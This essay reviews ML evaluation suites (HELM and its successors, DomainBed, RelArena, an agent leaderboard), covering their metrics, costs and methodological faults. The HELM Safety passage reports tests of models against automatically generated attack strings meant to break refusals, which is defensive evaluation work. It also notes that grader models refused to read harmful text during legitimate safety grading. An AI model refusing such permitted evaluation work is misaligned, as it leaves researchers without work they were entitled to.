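HELM measures fairness in much the same way. It rewrites questions in African American English, or replaces words that indicate a person's race or sex, and again counts the worst result. When a dataset records who wrote a text or whom it is about, HELM also reports accuracy for each group. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting one group's text can't reproduce all the ways groups write differently. Speakers of a dialect may also ask about different things, so a model could do well on the rewritten questions and still serve those speakers badly.

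Efficiency is harder to compare because the response time of a commercial model depends on the provider's chips and on how many other people are using them. HELM estimates the time for each request from its length:

$$\text{time} = F(p) + g\cdot o$$

where $p$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, $o$ the number in the answer, $F(p)$ the time the model needs to read the prompt and $g$ the time it needs for each token it writes. If reading takes 0.2 seconds and each token of the answer takes 0.03, a 50-token answer takes 1.7 seconds.

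HELM gives two versions of this figure. The "denoised" time estimates what a customer would see on the provider's own hardware without delays caused by other users. The "idealized" time assumes the same Nvidia chips and software for every model, so it is better for comparing designs, but it is available only for models whose design is public.

HELM estimates the energy used in training by multiplying the number of chips by their average power, the hours of training and 1.1, which allows for cooling. So 1,000 chips that each draw 0.4 kilowatts for 30 days use about 317,000 kilowatt-hours. Some developers had published too little information for even this rough estimate.

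### Coverage before and after

Before HELM, the average model had published results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, or about three of the 16. Google's T5 and a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic had not been tested on any of the same datasets. HELM raised the average to 96.0%, and technical problems with particular models account for the missing results.

The 17.9% figure is generous because it counts results no matter how they were obtained. Some developers had trained their model on a task before testing it, while others had only shown it a few examples. HELM gave all 30 models the same simple prompts with five worked examples, and repeated the tests with three different choices of examples. Prompt formats alone can move a score by tens of points, so this standardization was probably as valuable as the extra coverage.

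The evaluation took 4,939 runs and 17.4 million queries. Testing the commercial models cost $38,001, and testing the open ones took about 19,500 GPU hours.

### What became of the seven metrics

In HELM's launch post, *Language Models are Changing AI*, Bommasani, Liang and Lee promised a map of language models that the team would keep updating. Thirteen months later, in *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) called the original "quite heavyweight" and introduced a smaller suite.

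| Quality | In HELM Lite | Explanation or later home |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Kept | Still the main measure in later suites |
| Calibration | Dropped | Many newer models did not reveal their probabilities |
| Robustness | Dropped | It correlated well with accuracy |
| Fairness | Dropped | It correlated well with accuracy |
| Bias | Left for a separate safety suite | HELM Safety uses BBQ |
| Toxicity | Left for a separate safety suite | HELM Safety tests responses to harmful requests |
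| Efficiency | Not among the announced measures | No explanation |

HELM Lite also used one set of worked examples instead of three and left out an expensive test of document search. The savings allowed it to add tests of medicine, law and translation.

The correlation with accuracy is a weaker reason for dropping robustness and fairness than it seems, because HELM's way of measuring them partly guaranteed it. The announcement claims the correlation only for the first HELM's measures, "the simple ones we defined." The correlation is a fair reason to skip typo tests, but it doesn't show that a more demanding robustness test would be redundant.

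*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on harmful requests, then added text that a program had designed to break down a model's refusals. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | Ordinary requests | Requests with attack strings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.879 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.913 | 0.625 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.898 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.765 |
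| Llama 3 8B | 0.727 | 0.630 |

GPT-4 Turbo ranks third of the nine models on ordinary requests and sixth under attack, while Llama 3 8B rises from sixth to third. The exact order under attack means little, because only about 0.03 separates third place from sixth. But GPT-4 Turbo lost a third of its score under attack and GPT-4o mini lost a tenth, a difference nobody could have predicted from their scores on ordinary requests.

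The original HELM grid showed accuracy and bias for the same use, but HELM Safety does not, because it tests discrimination on BBQ, which has its own questions. It averages its five tests into one score for each of 24 models. Two of those models also grade the answers on four of the tests. Kaiyom and colleagues chose them partly because other candidates refused to read harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, graded only 72.8% of one weak model's answers.

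A third suite, HELM Capabilities, appeared in March 2025. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, it has five tests, covering general knowledge, science, following instructions, dialogue and mathematics, and scores each by the quality of the answers. Like SuperGLUE, it has several tasks but one kind of metric. Two HELM offshoots, HEIM for text-to-image models and AHELM for audio models, kept the broad approach and include fairness and robustness.

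The documentation for Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* still lists metrics for efficiency, bias and toxicity, so a lack of software doesn't explain why those scores are missing. Anyone who wants them can compute many of them, but has to pay for the runs.

### Making the selection rule part of the method

HELM tests finished models, so it cannot correct for differences in how they were trained. DomainBed, from 2020, evaluates training methods for domain generalisation, where a network learns from several kinds of data, such as photographs and cartoons, and is then tested on a kind it has never seen, such as sketches.

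In this field it is unclear how to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints. Validation data from the training domains may favour the wrong model, and validation data from the new domain would give away what the test is supposed to hide. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method without a rule for this choice is incomplete. DomainBed offers three:

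- choose by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains
- leave out each training domain in turn and choose by accuracy on it
- choose by accuracy on the test domain, which papers should label as an unrealistic advantage

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared nine algorithms on seven image collections. It tried the same number of randomly chosen settings for each algorithm and repeated the whole comparison three times with new random choices. The baseline, which minimises the average error and ignores which domain each image comes from, matched the best published results. As with LoRA and the LSTM, much of the apparent progress in domain generalization had come from the way researchers ran the comparisons.

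*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that DomainBed may make some methods look worse than they are. If all the training domains share a misleading clue, like the grass behind the cows in the earlier example, a network that relies on it will score higher on validation data from those domains. A method might therefore produce a better network during training that is not selected.

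The objection is right about the mechanism, but a user who has no labelled data from the new domain can't pick the better network either. A method deserves credit for that network only if it comes with a rule for finding it. The 2022 paper goes on to propose such a rule, which is what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had asked for.

### RelArena and TabArena

The same faults turned up again in relational learning, a newer field in which a program makes predictions from a database of linked tables, such as how racing drivers will place. Hayler, Flöge and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning*, found that papers routinely copied baseline scores from one another, although the scores came from different conditions.

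One group of methods had access to race results from after the official cut-off date. Removing that access lowered one model's ROC AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) by more than ten points on two tasks. On another task, correcting faulty labels lowered scores by two to six points, so results from before and after early 2026 aren't directly comparable. Two well-known methods, RelGNN and RelGT, were tuned, but the baseline they were reported to beat was not.

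Baselines also had bugs. In a later version of the underlying benchmark, one baseline received only missing values at test time and scored 50%, the same as guessing.

RelArena, the suite that Hayler and colleagues released in August 2026, accepts two kinds of entry. For a "model", the developer supplies only a range of settings. RelArena picks the settings to try, uses the validation score to decide when to stop training, and gives each method roughly the same amount of computation. A "system" may include its own tuning procedure. The idea comes from TabArena, a benchmark for predictions from a single table, whose scoring software RelArena also uses.

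The split between models and systems affects which entry ranks first. TabPFN-Rel leads the models over 21 tasks, but a system called RT-PluRel beats it. Excluding data preparation, RT-PluRel also took five to thirty times as long to run, depending on the version of TabPFN-Rel. RT-PluRel's lead could come from its network or its tuning, and that uncertainty would not have been visible without the split.

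Equal tuning mattered less here than in the LoRA studies. RelGNN improved a lot with it, but most methods did not reliably improve over their default settings. Improper access to later race results distorted earlier comparisons far more than unequal tuning did. A rule that repeats each driver's or customer's typical past value also beat RelGNN and RelGT on four tasks each.

RelArena ran every method with a single seed, so it fixes the problem of tuning but not that of chance variation between runs. Running times still differ widely, which may favour methods that use more compute. Prior Labs, the company behind the suite, also makes TabPFN-Rel. Hayler and colleagues acknowledge this conflict of interest, but say they took their tasks and scoring from existing benchmarks and published the code. Outsiders can therefore check for bias, but nobody can rule it out until they do.

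### Agents

Researchers at Princeton University run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which does for agents some of what HELM did for language models. It runs all agents with one harness and publishes the cost of each result next to its accuracy. Its 2025 paper covers nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 attempts at a total cost of about $40,000. Running the commercial models in HELM cost close to the same amount, but each agent attempt costs nearly two dollars, so the same money buys far fewer test cases.

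Most agent benchmarks publish less information than comprehensive evaluation suites do. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (January 2026), Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues asked whether existing benchmarks could help a government office decide whether to use an agent. They collected about 1,300 papers and used a language model to label each one, after checking its labels against those of human experts on 54 papers.

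| What the papers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Cost | 20.7% |
| Fairness | 1.9% |
| Neither | 77.6% |

One paper reported both. No benchmark met all of the audit's criteria, which also included realistic tasks, public-sector tasks and steps that depend on one another as they do in a real office.

The fairness figure is the less certain of the two. Human experts often disagreed about whether a paper measured fairness, and the definition was broad enough to include a comparison of accuracy across 11 languages. Fairness also has no obvious meaning for some agent tasks, such as repairing software. But every agent costs money to run, so it is harder to excuse the four fifths of papers that left out the cost.

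The audit has no count for robustness. Rystrøm and colleagues wanted one, but papers defined robustness in so many ways that they gave up.

Many buyers look at a commercial index instead. Artificial Analysis, whose tests of Claude Fable 5.1 reported cost per task alongside the score, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October 2026. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers understand much more clearly how to raise scores than how to make meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

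### Which suite addresses which fault

| Suite | Coverage | Robustness | Fairness | Cost | Tuning | Seeds | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | 42 scenarios | Mild alterations | Alterations, some group scores | Time, energy | Same prompts | Three choices of examples | Not relevant |
| DomainBed | Seven image collections | New domains | No | No | Same random search | Three repetitions | Explicit selection rules |
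| AlgoPerf | Eight workloads at first | No | No | Training time | Fixed rules | Five repetitions | Time to a target |
| RelArena | 21 tasks | No | No | Running times | Roughly equal computation | One | Early stopping for "models" |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine benchmarks | No | No | Dollars, tokens | Shared harness | Mostly one run | Not relevant |

None of these suites covers both fairness and the tuning of training methods. Suites that test finished models can compare many qualities but don't control how the models were trained. Suites that control training mostly measure only accuracy or speed, perhaps because they already require many training runs for each method. WILDS comes closest to covering both, since it compares training methods by their accuracy under real distribution shifts and for the worst-off group.

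### Objections and the maintainers' replies

Using the same prompt for every model suits some models better than others. Liang and colleagues concede this in the original paper, and say that a model that does poorly on HELM may do well elsewhere. They kept the prompts simple to encourage models that respond to plain language, without special wording for each one.

The objection became more serious as chatbots replaced models that only continue a text. In HELM Lite, chatbots sometimes lost marks for giving the right answer in the wrong format, and GPT-4 Turbo finished below the older GPT-4 because it followed the instructions less well. Liang and colleagues reply that format hardly matters to a human reader but matters a lot when another program has to use the answer. That is a good defence for someone building software on top of a model, but the score still mixes the ability to do the mathematics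 with the ability to follow instructions.

A common protocol can exclude some models. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) turned off the reasoning mode in models that allow this and left out models that always reason. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it doesn't help a buyer who would use the reasoning mode. HELM's software has also had faults, like the shared harness behind the odd MMLU scores. In June 2026, a notice was added to the HELM Arabic page that a bug had affected the leaderboard's first version.

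HELM uses typos as a crude test of robustness. Liang and colleagues say that better tests were impractical at their scale. Measuring a distribution shift requires knowing what was in a model's training data, which developers rarely disclose, and finding the worst case under attack requires a great many queries to each model. Both reasons are sound, and they explain why HELM's robustness scores are a poor substitute for testing a model on the buyer's own data.

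Liang and colleagues hoped that HELM Lite's overall results would stay stable with one choice of worked examples instead of three. This is reasonable if the choice adds an independent error of size $s$ to each scenario. The error in one scenario then rises from $0.58s$ to $s$, but the error in the average over HELM Lite's ten scenarios is only $0.32s$. Readers can therefore trust the average more than the score for any single scenario, which is a drawback for those who want a model for one job.

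### Expense and ageing

One answer to the expense is to ask each model fewer questions. Stanford CRFM added adaptive testing to HELM in June 2025, using the Rasch model from educational testing. It gives the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

Question difficulties come from earlier models' results. After each answer, the software estimates the new model's ability and picks the question that would provide the most information about it. This information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability of answering correctly, so it is greatest when $p$ is 0.5. A question the model would get right 95% of the time provides less than a fifth as much.

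The question difficulties came from 183 models' answers to more than 78,000 questions. In a trial with Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, 200 questions chosen this way gave a more accurate estimate than 200 random ones. The method therefore reduces the number of questions needed to measure accuracy, but it doesn't help measure the qualities that HELM dropped. It also can't use a question until many models have answered it, so it helps least with new tests.

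An ageing suite most needs new tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* lists the test of that name, one of the five in HELM Safety, as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to tell good models apart. Kaiyom and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2024 and called for harder benchmarks. They also warned that the best models on their leaderboard would very probably still behave unsafely in some situations.

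On June 1, 2026, HELM went into maintenance mode. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers will look after the code as time allows, but the leaderboards will get no new evaluations. Tests may also stop working when companies withdraw models or change their APIs. The last official releases of HELM Safety and HELM Capabilities date from November 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru, so someone choosing between today's leading models won't find them there.
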